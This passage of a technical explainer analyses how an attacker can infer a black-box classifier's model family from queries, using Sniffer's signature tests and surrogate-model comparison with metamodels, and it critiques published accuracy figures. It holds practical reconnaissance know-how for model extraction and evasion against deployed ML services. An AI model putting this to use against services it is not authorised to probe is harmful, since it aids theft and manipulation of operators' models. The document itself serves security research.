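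As a check, they used the groups to choose which technique to try next on 50 new datasets, always moving to an untried group, with the aim of reaching high accuracy in few attempts. Their 18 groups beat 17 textbook families on 28 datasets, tied on 11 and lost on 11. This is decent evidence that the groups reflect something real, although choosing a good technique is a different problem from identifying an unknown one.

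A more serious limitation for family inference is that the taxonomy compares only models trained on the same data. An attacker faces one model trained on unknown data, and two trees trained on different loan records may well disagree more than a tree and a network trained on the same records. The distances therefore show which families are likely to be confused, but not how often an attacker would identify the family correctly.

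### Is the family worth naming?

If linear SVMs can be grouped with logistic regression on one set of problems and with radial SVMs on another, "family" may be too vague a target. This is a good objection to families named after learning algorithms, because algorithms don't correspond one to one with the forms of function they produce. Logistic regression, linear SVMs and equal-variance naive Bayes are different algorithms that all produce linear rules, while a single algorithm, the SVM, produces linear or curved rules depending on its kernel.

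An attacker who wants to copy or fool the model generally needs to know the model's functional form. The four-query solution for logistic regression works equally well if the lender used equal-variance naive Bayes, which has the same form. An accuracy figure that counts such mix-ups, like those between logistic regression and generalised linear models in *Cracking black-box models*, as failures understates how useful family inference is.

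This defence works for exact matches but weakens as the match gets looser. The naive Bayes model with standard deviations of 21 and 20 is practically linear for applicants with ordinary incomes. An attacker who mistakes it for logistic regression will expect a refusal at an income of −400,000 and never discover that the service approves the application.

Models of the same form can also differ greatly in size. A random forest cuts the input space into boxes, so in principle it could be written as one very large tree. A forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each makes 700 checks, and if these are spread evenly over three features, they divide the space into nearly 13 million boxes. An attack that maps a tree leaf by leaf is practical for eight leaves but impractical for that many boxes. The attacker therefore needs to know that the model is a forest, as well as that it uses axis-aligned boxes.

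Models of one form may also differ in how they respond to disturbances. In *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2022) took one representative of each of the 18 groups, added random noise to the test inputs and used kappa to measure how much each model's answers changed. Clustering on those changes gave three main groups, which did not match the earlier ones. C5.0 trees were grouped with naive Bayes, and logistic regression with random forests. This suggests that grouping models by agreement is a poor guide to which ones are fragile, although the experiment used only three datasets and random noise is much milder than a deliberate attack.

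The algorithm matters once an attacker can influence the training data. Suppose a linear SVM, a logistic regression and a naive Bayes model have identical boundaries, and someone adds a fake borrower to the lender's records, far on the correct side. When the lender retrains the models, the SVM's boundary stays the same, because only points at or inside its margin affect it. The logistic regression boundary shifts a little. The naive Bayes boundary may shift a lot, since an extreme value moves the class mean and inflates the variance.

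The learning family also matters to anyone trying to learn about the borrowers. In equal-variance naive Bayes, a feature's weight times its variance is the difference between the two class means, so someone who knows the variance of incomes can work out how much more the approved borrowers earned on average. Applying the same formula to a logistic regression weight generally gives the wrong answer, because that weight also reflects the other features.

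An auditor may need to identify the algorithm simply to check that the lender used the method it declared. If the declared and suspected methods both produce linear rules, queries alone can't show which one the lender used, and the auditor will have to ask for the training records or the code.

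## How can a few well-chosen queries reveal the family?

A classifier's prediction rule determines how its score changes when an input changes. An attacker who can see the scores can therefore choose queries to test for a pattern that one family's rule produces and others don't. In a logistic regression, for instance, the log-odds rise by the same amount with every extra 1,000 of income, whatever the applicant's debt. Such a pattern is a signature of the family, and an attacker can check for some signatures with fewer than ten queries.

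Sniffer, which Ma and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, looks for signatures. The user enters the service's address, the number of features and a rough range for each. Sniffer then generates inputs, sends them in the format and at the rate that the platform allows, and runs its tests on the returned scores. It tests in a fixed order, first for trees, then for kernel models, linear models and neural networks. Each test also produces a "confidence", which is just the percentage of data points that passed.

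### Trees: constant scores under small steps

A decision tree gives exactly the same score to every applicant in the same box. In a logistic regression, adding $s$ to feature $i$ adds $w_is$ to the log-odds, so the score changes unless $w_i$ is zero.

Sniffer's tree test takes a random input, adds a fixed step $s$ to one feature and compares the model's scores before and after the change. It repeats this a set number of times, and if the two scores match every time, Sniffer labels the model a tree or forest.

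The step has to be small. Suppose a tree's score jumps at four incomes between 0 and 200,000. A step of 1,000 crosses a jump 2% of the time, so the tree passes 50 checks in a row only 36% of the time. A forest's score might jump at 200 incomes. The forest would then pass all 50 checks about 60% of the time with a step of 10, and 95% of the time with a step of 1. But a step of 1 also barely changes a smooth model's score. If 20,000 of extra income adds 1 to a logistic regression's log-odds, a step of 1 changes the score by at most 0.0000125, which an attacker can see only if the service returns about five decimals or more.

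Several models that aren't trees also pass this test. The most obvious is nearest neighbours with equal votes, which passes because a slightly higher income rarely changes which borrowers are closest. Sniffer has no test for nearest neighbours and would probably call such a model a tree.

Logistic regression can also produce scores that change in steps, depending on how the operator prepares the inputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes Amazon's default at the time, which split each numeric feature into bins with equal numbers of training examples and gave the model only the bin, so the score changed only at bin edges. Recalibration after training can have a similar effect. Isotonic regression, a method described in scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, passes the model's output through a non-decreasing step function,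 which gives even a smooth model flat stretches.

The positions of the jumps can separate nearest neighbours from trees. Take $K=1$ and two stored borrowers with different outcomes, one with income 40 and debt 10 (in thousands) and the other with income 50 and debt 14. The model switches from one to the other where the two distances are equal, on the line

$$10\,x_{\text{income}}+4\,x_{\text{debt}}=498.$$

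The jump is at an income of 45 when debt is 12, and at 43 when debt is 17. In a tree, the jump would stay at the same income unless the change in debt crossed another threshold. Finding one jump to the nearest 10 within a range of 100,000 takes 14 queries by repeated halving, so comparing two jumps takes 28, plus a few to find a range that contains a single jump.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, BigML's responses also listed the features that the tree had checked on the way to its answer, so an attacker who sent an incomplete application could see which feature came next. Leaf scores were a less reliable guide to a tree's size. One public model, trained on a survey about steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of class and score.

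### Nearest neighbours: scores in multiples of 1/K

Nearest-neighbour scores with equal votes are multiples of $1/K$, so if 20 queries across the input space return only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the obvious guess is $K=5$. A smooth model that returns three decimals would give exactly 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 in roughly 0.4% of queries, so a few such scores make a smooth model very unlikely.

Scores that are multiples of $1/K$ are consistent with nearest neighbours, but they don't rule out a random forest. By default, scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* grows 100 trees until each leaf contains training examples of only one class. Every tree then contributes 0 or 1, and the average is a multiple of 1/100, just as it would be for nearest neighbours with $K=100$. A single fully grown tree returns only 0 and 1, which is consistent with any $K$. In both cases the attacker has to look at where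 the scores jump.

scikit-learn's *sklearn.neighbors.KNeighborsClassifier* can weight each neighbour by the inverse of its distance. This hides the multiples of $1/K$ when queries are near the training data, but scores for distant queries are still close to those multiples. If $K = 5$ and all five neighbours are between 1,000 and 1,010 units from the query, their weights differ by at most 1% and the score is within 0.003 of a multiple of 0.2. An attacker who suspects weighted neighbours should therefore query far from the training data.

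### Radial kernels: flat scores far from the data

The radial kernel $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$ decays with distance, so a radial SVM's score approaches a constant far from the data, for example 0.62 after Platt scaling.

Sniffer's kernel test adds a huge number $h$ to one feature, queries the service, adds a small random change $p$, and queries again. If the two scores are nearly equal, Sniffer labels the model's kernel as nonlinear.

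"Huge" may be more than the test needs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out the necessary distance for a radial basis function network, which adds up radial kernels for each class and applies softmax. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point, $C$ the number of classes and $A$ the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every score is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/C$ once

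$$r^2\ \ge\ \frac1\gamma\log\frac{A}{\log(1+C\varepsilon)}.$$

For two classes with $\gamma=1$, $A=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that gives $r\approx2.5$. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the scores are almost constant 2.5 standard deviations from the nearest training point.

ReLU networks behave differently. Hein and colleagues proved that as an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, in almost any direction, the softmax score of one class approaches 1. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one the logits are linear functions of the input. The moving input eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance. The proof assumes the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. The result also holds for networks with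 convolutional layers, residual layers and max pooling.

However, a score also flattens as it approaches 1. At an income of 10 million, the logistic regression above has log-odds of about 500. Double-precision arithmetic already rounds the score to exactly 1 at log-odds of about 37, so adding $p$ changes nothing and the model passes the kernel test. Ma and colleagues mention converting scores back to logits, but only for linear models. Unless Sniffer also converts scores to logits here, or ignores scores near 0 and 1, logistic regression, ReLU networks and naive Bayes will all pass the kernel test.

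The rate at which the log-odds grow is a better signature than flatness:

| Model | Log-odds at a large distance $t$ from the data |
|---|---|
| Tree or unweighted nearest neighbours | Constant |
| Radial-kernel SVM | Level off |
| Logistic regression or ReLU network | Grow in proportion to $t$ |
| Gaussian naive Bayes with unequal variances | Grow in proportion to $t^2$ |
| Polynomial-kernel SVM of degree $q$ | Grow in proportion to $t^q$ |

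Doubling the distance roughly doubles the log-odds of a logistic regression and quadruples those of Gaussian naive Bayes. The attacker must measure outside the training data but before the score rounds to 1, which happens at log-odds of about 7.6 if the service returns three decimals. The last row also shows a gap in Sniffer. Its kernel test checks for radial kernels, so there is no reason to expect it to detect polynomial ones.

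Some networks' scores do level off at intermediate values far from the data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network for each input, keeps the logits bounded. The scores then need not approach 1, and the network can be mistaken for a radial SVM. Batch normalisation, which rescales using statistics from the training data, does not guarantee bounded logits. Rashid and colleagues also propose adding a class whose logit outgrows all the others away from the data, so that the network classifies far-away inputs as "none of these". A neural network's behaviour far from the data therefore depends partly on design choices unrelated to its family.

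The test also needs a service that accepts inputs far from the training data. A loan service may reject an income of 10 million, and pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues use this limit to train image networks that return nearly uniform scores on noise. An attacker who sent noise to one of these networks would see the same behavior as from a radial kernel.

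### Linear models: equations with a solution

Suppose a service with two features returns these scores for "approve":

| Query | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 |

If the model is a logistic regression, the first row gives its offset, 0.5. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) subtracts 2, so the weights are 1.5 and −2. At (1, 1) the log-odds must then be $1.5-2+0.5=0$, which means a score of 0.5. If the attacker sends that fourth query and the service returns 0.7, the model is not a logistic regression.

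All the evidence about the family comes from this fourth query, because the equations from the first three have a solution whatever the model.

Even a score of 0.5 at (1, 1) does not establish that the model is linear, because any model whose log-odds are a sum of one term per feature passes this check, even if those terms are curved. For example, replacing $1.5x_1$ with $0.5x_1^2+x_1$, which Gaussian naive Bayes could produce, leaves all four scores unchanged. The models differ at (2, 0), where the linear one gives 0.971 and the curved one gives 0.989. A test for linearity therefore needs at least three values of each feature, or check points in general positions.

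Ma and colleagues solve for the weights from $C\cdot n+C$ input-output pairs, where $n$ is the number of features, and call the model linear if the solution's error is below a set bound. For the loan service, with two classes and three features, that means eight queries, four to determine the plane and four to check it. On larger problems, the formula gives many more queries than necessary. The colour images in CIFAR-10, one of Sniffer's built-in datasets, have 3,072 values and ten classes, so the formula gives 30,730 pairs. But under softmax the log-ratio of any two class scores is linear in the input, and each query gives all the ratios at once, so 3,073 queries determine the weights and a few dozen more would check them.

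A ReLU network can pass as linear if all the queries fall within one of its linear regions, which is a good reason to spread them widely. Real linear models can also fail the test. With more than two classes, an operator may use one-vs-rest, which trains one logistic regression per class and rescales the results to sum to one. The log-ratios are then no longer linear. By default, scikit-learn's calibration tool averages the probabilities from several copies of a model, and an average of logistic curves is not quite a logistic curve. The copies share most of their training data, so the error is probably small, but a test with a strict bound would still reject the model.

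Tramèr and colleagues had already used this kind of check in 2016, which they called "extract-and-test". The attacker tries each candidate form in turn, solves for its parameters and compares the result with answers kept aside, reusing the same queries every time. On the live services, they concluded that Amazon used softmax and BigML used one-vs-rest. This is good evidence that scores can reveal fine details of a model, but it doesn't test whether an attacker can recognise an unknown family, because they already knew from the services and their documentation that both models were logistic regressions.

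### Naive Bayes: no interaction between features

Sniffer has no test for naive Bayes, but the prediction rule suggests one. *Discriminative classification with generative features* writes the log-odds as a constant plus one term per feature, each the log of how much likelier that feature's value is in one class than in the other:

$$L(x)=c+\sum_j g_j(x_j).$$

To check whether a model has this form, change feature $i$ and feature $j$ separately, then both together, and combine the four results:

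$$\Delta_{ij}=L(x)-L(x^{(i)})-L(x^{(j)})+L(x^{(ij)}),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is $x$ with feature $i$ set to a reference value. The constant cancels, and so does every $g_j$, because each value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) uses this mixed difference to measure how strongly two inputs interact, averaging its absolute value over many pairs of inputs and references. For naive Bayes it is always zero.

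The attacker must use log-odds here. In the example above, they give $0+1.5-2+0.5=0$, while the probabilities give 0.059, which would suggest an interaction that doesn't exist. A radial kernel multiplies its features' contributions, so the mixed difference doesn't vanish. With one support vector at (0, 0), weight 1 and $\gamma=1$, comparing (1, 1) with (0, 0) gives a mixed difference of about 0.40 in the raw SVM score.

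Most of the queries can serve several pairs of features, as *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) notes about its own interaction detector. Covering every pair among $n$ features takes one query for the starting input, $n$ for single changes and $n(n-1)/2$ for double changes, which makes seven queries for three features and 56 for ten.

A result of zero shows that the log-odds are additive, which is true of many models besides naive Bayes. Every logistic regression passes the test, as does the broader class that *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) calls logistic additive models, which apply a separate curve to each feature and add up the results. One of these, the explainable boosting machine without interaction terms, uses step functions as its curves, so it passes both the tree test and the naive Bayes test. Amazon's binned logistic regression passes both for the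 same reason.

The attacker can also test for Gaussian naive Bayes specifically, because each $g_j$ is then a parabola. If $L_0,L_1,L_2,L_3$ are the log-odds at four equally spaced values of one feature, a parabola always gives $L_3-3L_2+3L_1-L_0=0$, and most freely fitted curves don't. *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) describes a narrower version in which all features have the same variance within a class. The squared terms then share one coefficient, so an attacker could recognise this version too.

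Conversely, naive Bayes often looks like a linear classifier. The last section showed this for equal variances, and *Discriminative classification with generative features* derives the same result for yes/no features and Poisson-distributed counts. A spam filter that uses naive Bayes on the presence or absence of words is therefore exactly linear.

### Neural networks: adversarial examples that transfer

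Sniffer's last test is based on adversarial examples rather than a prediction rule. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a model err, and one made for a local model sometimes fools another model too. Ma and colleagues assume that this happens more often when the two models have similar structures. Sniffer trains three local networks (fully connected, convolutional and recurrent), makes adversarial examples for each with an optimisation method called L-BFGS, and sends them to the target model. It then picks the network type whose examples fooled the target most often.

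Taking the highest of three success rates always selects a network type, even if the rates are 4%, 3% and 2%. The paper sets no minimum rate for calling the model a network. A polynomial SVM or Gaussian naive Bayes model that the first three tests didn't identify could therefore be labelled a "convolutional network". The three types also suit images and text better than a loan application with three numbers, whose order means nothing.

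ReLU networks do have an exact signature, which Sniffer doesn't use. Along any straight line through the input space, their log-odds consist of straight pieces joined at kinks. An attacker can query three equally spaced points close together on such a line and compute $L(x-s)-2L(x)+L(x+s)$, where the step $s$ changes all the features at once. For a ReLU network, the result is zero except where a kink falls between the points. If it is zero nearly everywhere but the log-odds don't fit a single plane, a ReLU network is a strong candidate. This test only works if the service returns many decimals, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance.

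### Why the order matters

A decision tree can pass the later tests as well as its own. Its score is constant beyond its last threshold, which satisfies the kernel test. If all the queries land in one leaf, the linear equations have a solution with zero weights. A radial SVM queried only far from its data also gives this zero-weight solution. Ma and colleagues therefore test first for the properties they consider exclusive to one type, and they ask anyone who adds a test to follow the same principle.

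By that principle, a nearest-neighbour test based on the positions of jumps should come before the tree test, because nearest-neighbour models also pass it. The naive Bayes test should come after the linear test, because every linear model is additive and so passes both.

When the tests are applied in a fixed order, an early mistake is final. A logistic regression that passes the kernel test with a score stuck at 1 never reaches the linear test, which it would have passed easily. Sniffer shows the confidence of each test in a bar chart, so a careful user could notice two high bars and investigate. But the percentages need careful reading, because a nearest-neighbour model whose score stays the same after 96% of small steps gets a 96% confidence of being a tree.

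### With labels only

Most of these signatures disappear when the attacker sees only labels. Most small steps leave any classifier's label unchanged, and every family in the table above can return a constant label far from the data, so passing the tree or kernel test is not evidence of either family. Without scores, the attacker can't compute log-odds, and so can neither set up the linear equations nor compute mixed differences. Of Sniffer's four tests, only the one for neural networks still works, because counting successful adversarial examples requires only the predicted class.

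The attacker can still study the shape of the boundary. With three features, three boundary points define a plane, and a fourth shows whether the boundary stays on it. At 14 queries per point, this takes about 56 queries, compared with five for a similar check using exact scores. Comparing the jumps at two different debts also works with labels, but then it shows only whether the boundary runs along the axes.

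Services can also return only part of the full list of probabilities, such as the score of the top class. *블랙 박스 모델의 출력값을 이용한 AI 모델 종류 추론 공격* (2022), a Korean study, found that attackers could still infer a model's type from partial outputs.

### How well does Sniffer work?

The paper, a four-page description of a live demonstration, contains no accuracy figures or query totals. It also omits the values of the step $s$, the number of repetitions, the huge number $h$ and the error bound, although these settings largely determine which models pass.

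Ma and colleagues published their code, and Sniffer has a local mode that lets users upload their own models, so someone could measure its accuracy without paying a cloud provider. A useful trial would include nearest neighbours, naive Bayes and recalibrated models, because testing only the supported types would miss the errors that the derivations predict. No such evaluation seems to have appeared by late 2026, nor has a successor built on the same kind of tests. The published accuracy figures for tabular classifiers come from a different method, in which the attacker trains surrogates from several families and compares how well each matches the target model.

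## How well does comparison with surrogate models work?

In 2018, Fabra-Boluda and colleagues proposed inferring the family by comparing the target model with surrogates. *Cracking black-box models* contains the fullest version of the method and the most detailed results. The method's best variant identified the right family, out of 11, for about half of the target models. Unlike most signature tests, the method works with labels alone.

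### The procedure

For the loan service, with its three numeric features, the attacker would:

1. Invent 300 applicants, drawing each feature uniformly between its lowest and highest value. (A categorical feature would get one of its possible values at random.)
2. Send them to the service and record the decisions.
3. Train 11 surrogates on those decisions, one from each family on the list.
4. Invent another 300 applicants in the same way, and get a decision on each one from the service and from every surrogate.
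5. Measure how closely each surrogate agrees with the service on these new applicants.

The new applicants are necessary because some surrogates reproduce their training set perfectly whatever the target is. A nearest-neighbour surrogate with $K=1$, for example, returns the stored decision for each applicant in its training set.

The paper uses 100 inputs per feature for training and another 100 per feature for the comparison. This takes 600 queries for the loan service and 2,000 for a service with ten features.

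With labels, the measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Write $O$ for the target model and $A_i$ for the surrogate from family $i$. The simplest rule picks the family of the closest surrogate:

$$\hat f=\arg\max_i \kappa_i,\qquad \kappa_i=\kappa(O,A_i).$$

With scores, the paper replaces kappa by the mean absolute difference between the two models' scores. Over $m$ inputs, with $p_k$ the target's score for class $k$ and $q_{i,k}$ the surrogate's,

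$$\mu_i=-\frac1m\sum_{x}\sum_k\left|p_k(x)-q_{i,k}(x)\right|,\qquad \hat f=\arg\max_i\mu_i.$$

Because of the minus sign, a larger value means a closer match. If the service returns 0.63 and 0.37 for an applicant, and a surrogate returns 0.70 and 0.30, that applicant adds 0.14 to the sum.

The closest-surrogate rule uses only the largest of the 11 agreement values. If the forest surrogate has a kappa of 0.86, the tree surrogate 0.81 and the logistic regression 0.52, the rule returns "random forest". But if forests are generally better than trees at copying trees, a black box that is a single tree may produce the same values.

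The attacker can train a metamodel to learn such patterns. The attacker trains practice targets of known family on public datasets and runs the five steps on each. Each practice target becomes one row in a table, with its 11 agreement values and its family. A random forest trained on this table can then predict the real target's family from its agreement values. An attacker with score access can use 22 values, 11 of each kind. The practice targets run on the attacker's own computer, so they don't use up the query budget.

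### The 2025 experiment

Fabra-Boluda and colleagues took 25 datasets from OpenML-CC18, a curated set of classification problems. On each dataset they trained one target from each of the 11 families, for a total of 275 targets. They then trained 11 surrogates for every target, or 3,025 in all.

The metamodel was tested by leaving out one of the 25 datasets at a time. It learned from the 264 targets trained on the other 24 datasets and was then applied to the 11 targets trained on the one left out. This test is much closer to a real attack than the same researchers' 2020 taxonomy, which compared only models trained on the same data, because the metamodel has never seen a model trained on the target's dataset.

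The table gives the number of correct identifications for each family, out of 25.

| Family (algorithm) | Closest surrogate, labels | Closest surrogate, scores | Metamodel, labels | Metamodel, scores | Metamodel, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis (regularised) | 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Ensembles (random forest) | 12 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Decision trees (C5.0) | 11 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
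| SVM (radial kernel) | 17 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Neural networks (five hidden units) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Naive Bayes | 0 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Nearest neighbours ($K=5$) | 2 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Generalised linear models (penalised) | 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Partial least squares | 0 | 24 | 9 | 17 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 16 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| MARS | 12 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| **Correct out of 275** | 84 | 85 | 112 | 125 | 139 |
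| **Accuracy** | 30.5% | 30.9% | 40.7% | 45.5% | 50.5% |

Random guessing would get about 9%. (The paper swaps the two figures near 31% between its text and its table captions; the counts agree with the text.)

Three of these families are new here. Discriminant analysis fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class and, unlike naive Bayes, allows the features to be correlated. Partial least squares compresses the features into a few weighted sums, four in this experiment, and fits a linear model to those. MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) adds up hinge functions, which are zero up to a threshold on one feature and then rise linearly. It can also multiply hinges for different features.

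The standard error on the 50.5% is about three percentage points, and probably somewhat more because targets trained on the same dataset are not independent. The figures for single families are much less precise. Each family has only 25 targets, so a difference of three or four correct answers means very little.

How far an attacker can trust the metamodel's answer depends on which family it returns. When the metamodel used both labels and scores, 10 of its 14 "SVM" answers and 20 of its 30 "partial least squares" answers were right. Only 13 of its 31 "naive Bayes" answers were right, as were a third of its "discriminant analysis" answers. On average, its answers convey roughly 1.3 of the 3.5 bits needed to identify one of 11 families.

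### Why the closest surrogate is often from the wrong family

The closest-surrogate rule assumes that the best copy of a model comes from the model's own family, which is often false. With labels, the radial SVM, logistic regression and random forest surrogates were closest for 173 of the 275 targets, although only 75 of the targets belonged to those families. They were closest so often because these methods are good at learning from random, noise-free labels.

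A nearest-neighbour surrogate is often not the closest match for a nearest-neighbour target. The target stores past borrowers and the surrogate stores applicants the attacker invented, so their boundaries are jagged in different places. A radial SVM has a smoother boundary and tends to agree with the target more often. It was the closest surrogate for 11 of the 25 nearest-neighbour targets, while the nearest-neighbour surrogate was closest for two.

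Naive Bayes has a different problem because it computes its rule from the distribution of each class, and the attacker's uniform inputs are distributed differently from the lender's records. If the service approves applicants on one side of a sloping line, income and debt are correlated among the approved applicants that the attacker invented, and naive Bayes does not model that correlation. So even with unlimited queries, a naive Bayes surrogate need not reproduce a naive Bayes target. With labels, the naive Bayes surrogate was never the closest surrogate to a naive Bayes target.

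Partial least squares also failed completely with labels, for a reason that applies to linear models in general. The service always gives the same applicant the same decision, so a plane separates a linear target's labels without error. Unpenalised logistic regression is well suited to finding such a plane, whereas the penalised version pulls its weights towards zero and partial least squares fits the labels as if they were ordinary numbers. Unpenalised logistic regression was therefore the closest surrogate for 12 of the 25 partial least squares targets and nine of the 25 penalised models.

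Using scores to compare the surrogates with the target changes which errors occur but doesn't reduce them. Correct identifications of partial least squares rose from none to 24, but its surrogate was also the closest one to 14 random forests and 14 SVMs. This is probably because the methods differ in how confident they are. The surrogates are trained on the target's decisions, and scores are used only in the comparison. If a target forest gives every applicant in some sparse region a score of 0.6, the attacker's training set contains only approvals there. A forest surrogate then gives those applicants scores close to 1, an error of about 0.4.

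A partial least squares surrogate gives much less extreme scores. Caret, the R library the researchers used, applies softmax by default to predictions that already lie mostly between 0 and 1. With two classes, this keeps nearly all the surrogate's scores between 0.27 and 0.73. These scores are close to those of any target with moderate scores, whatever the shape of the target's boundary.

The metamodel helps because targets from one family can consistently match the same wrong surrogate best. If nearest-neighbour targets usually produce a high kappa for the radial SVM, a lower one for the nearest-neighbour surrogate and a poor one for the linear models, a random forest can learn to recognise that pattern. With labels, nearest-neighbour identifications rose from 2 to 15 and naive Bayes identifications from 0 to 12. Logistic regression fell from 16 to 5, because its earlier success came largely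 from a surrogate that was the closest match for almost any roughly linear target.

### Why more queries stop helping

Fabra-Boluda and colleagues tried different numbers of queries before settling on 100 per feature. Beyond a certain point, extra queries did not improve accuracy, because they remove only some of the error.

Testing on more inputs reduces sampling noise. If a surrogate agrees with the target on 90% of inputs, the standard error of the measured agreement is 1.7 percentage points with 300 test inputs and 0.5 with 3,000. Once the noise is small compared with the gaps between agreement rates, adding more inputs rarely changes the surrogates' ranking.

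More training queries can make the gaps smaller, because a forest, a radial SVM and a nearest-neighbour surrogate can all approximate almost any boundary given enough labels. Their mistakes differ after training on a few hundred labels, which helps the attacker tell the families apart, but with a million labels all three would be nearly perfect copies and the attacker would have to rely on tiny differences in kappa.

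Variation between datasets is probably the largest remaining source of error. A tree trained on medical records may produce agreement values similar to those of a MARS model trained on loans. Extra queries measure those values more precisely but do not change them. Adding practice datasets would help more, since the metamodel has only 24 examples of each family to learn from, and practice targets require no queries to the black box.

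The choice of queries also matters. The experiment drew each feature between its lowest and highest values in the original dataset, a range an outsider would have to guess. Even with the true range, one extreme record can put most of the queries far from the real data. If one past borrower earned 5 million and everyone else earned under 200,000, then 96% of the invented applicants have incomes above 200,000, and the service may give nearly all of them the same decision. The normal distributions that Fabra-Boluda and colleagues used for the 2020 taxonomy put more of the inputs near the data and would waste fewer queries here.

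### What coarser groups would give

If most of the errors were mix-ups between close relatives, the 50.5% would greatly understate what the attacker learns. The published confusion matrices, which show how often each family was mistaken for each other one, make it possible to check. Merging the three linear families (penalised linear models, partial least squares and logistic regression) into one group and decision trees and random forests into another leaves eight groups:

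| Method | Correct with 11 families | Correct with 8 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Closest surrogate, labels | 84 (30.5%) | 129 (46.9%) |
| Closest surrogate, scores | 85 (30.9%) | 107 (38.9%) |
| Metamodel, labels | 112 (40.7%) | 148 (53.8%) |
| Metamodel, scores | 125 (45.5%) | 143 (52.0%) |
| Metamodel, both | 139 (50.5%) | 158 (57.5%) |

Guessing at random in proportion to the size of the groups would be right about 16% of the time, and always answering "linear" would be right 27% of the time. The merger raises the best method's accuracy by seven percentage points, but it raises these baselines too. Only 19 of this metamodel's 136 errors were between models in the same merged group, so most of its errors also get the form of the model wrong.

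The merger also reduces the benefit of scores. Adding scores to labels gives 27 more correct answers with 11 families but only 10 more with eight groups, where scores alone do slightly worse than labels. In this experiment, scores mostly helped to distinguish one linear method from another, which is of little use to an attacker who only needs to know that the model is linear.

The combined metamodel placed 57 of the 75 linear targets in the linear group. With precise scores, the equation test from the previous section should recognise nearly all 75, because for all three linear methods, at least as caret computes their scores, the log-ratio of any two class scores is a linear function of the features. For a service with three features and two classes, the test needs eight queries instead of 600. An attacker who has precise scores would do well to run the signature tests first and use surrogates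 only for the targets those tests don't identify.

Some of the other 117 errors are systematic. The metamodel labelled seven of the 25 SVMs as nearest neighbours, which also classify an input by its similarity to training examples. It confused trees and MARS models 11 times; both place thresholds on individual features. It confused neural networks and the linear families 16 times, perhaps because a network with only five hidden units often learns a nearly flat decision boundary.

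Merging these pairs as well leaves five groups and brings the accuracy to 71%. This figure overstates how well the method works, because the groups were chosen after seeing the errors, and always answering with the largest group would score 36%. An answer like "linear model or neural network" is also not much help to someone choosing an attack.

The metamodel correctly identified only six of the 25 discriminant analysis targets and spread the remaining 19 across eight other families. Regularised discriminant analysis has two settings that move its boundary between flat and curved, so the same algorithm can produce quite different models on different datasets.

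### One algorithm for each family

The experiment makes a real attack look easier than it would be, mainly because each family consists of one algorithm with largely fixed settings. Every "SVM", for instance, has a radial kernel and the same penalty for errors. The surrogates use the same algorithms and settings as the targets, so the attacker in effect knows how the lender would have configured each type of model and only has to find out which type the lender used.

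How much a difference in settings between the practice models and the target matters probably varies by family. In the 2020 taxonomy, only some changes of settings, such as a different SVM kernel, moved a technique to another group. An attacker whose practice SVMs all have radial kernels has little chance of recognising a linear SVM as an SVM. Calling it a linear model would be more useful, but the paper's scoring would count that as an error. A lender's neural network may also have thousands of hidden units, which can give it a far more complicated boundary than a network with five.

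Some of the settings are odd even for a model meant only to represent its family. The random forest, for example, considers 64 features at each split. On a dataset with fewer features, each split can use all of them, so the trees lose the random choice of features that normally makes them differ.

An attacker could deal with much of this by training practice targets with many different settings. Each family would then produce a wider range of agreement values, making the families harder to tell apart, but the metamodel's accuracy would better indicate how well the method works on real services. Until someone runs that experiment, 50.5% is best treated as the result for targets configured just as the attacker expects.

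### A closed list

The method can return only families on its list, which has no "none of these" option. When the target belongs to a family that isn't listed, the closest-surrogate rule still selects a listed family, and the metamodel still returns the one with the most votes.

The most serious omission is gradient boosting, the method behind popular libraries such as XGBoost. It adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The only ensemble in the experiment is a random forest. The C5.0 tree software can also do boosting, but the researchers ran it with a single tree. Boosted trees were the default choice for tabular data for decades, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report on a newer kind of model, so the test left out the kind of model that a lender is perhaps most likely to use.

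It is unclear which family the metamodel would return for a boosted model. "Random forest" would be a reasonable answer, since both kinds of model produce axis-aligned steps. In the 2020 taxonomy by Fabra-Boluda and colleagues, boosting joined the standard random forests when they used only datasets with more than two classes, but not when they used all the datasets. The metamodel might just as well return "decision tree" or "MARS".

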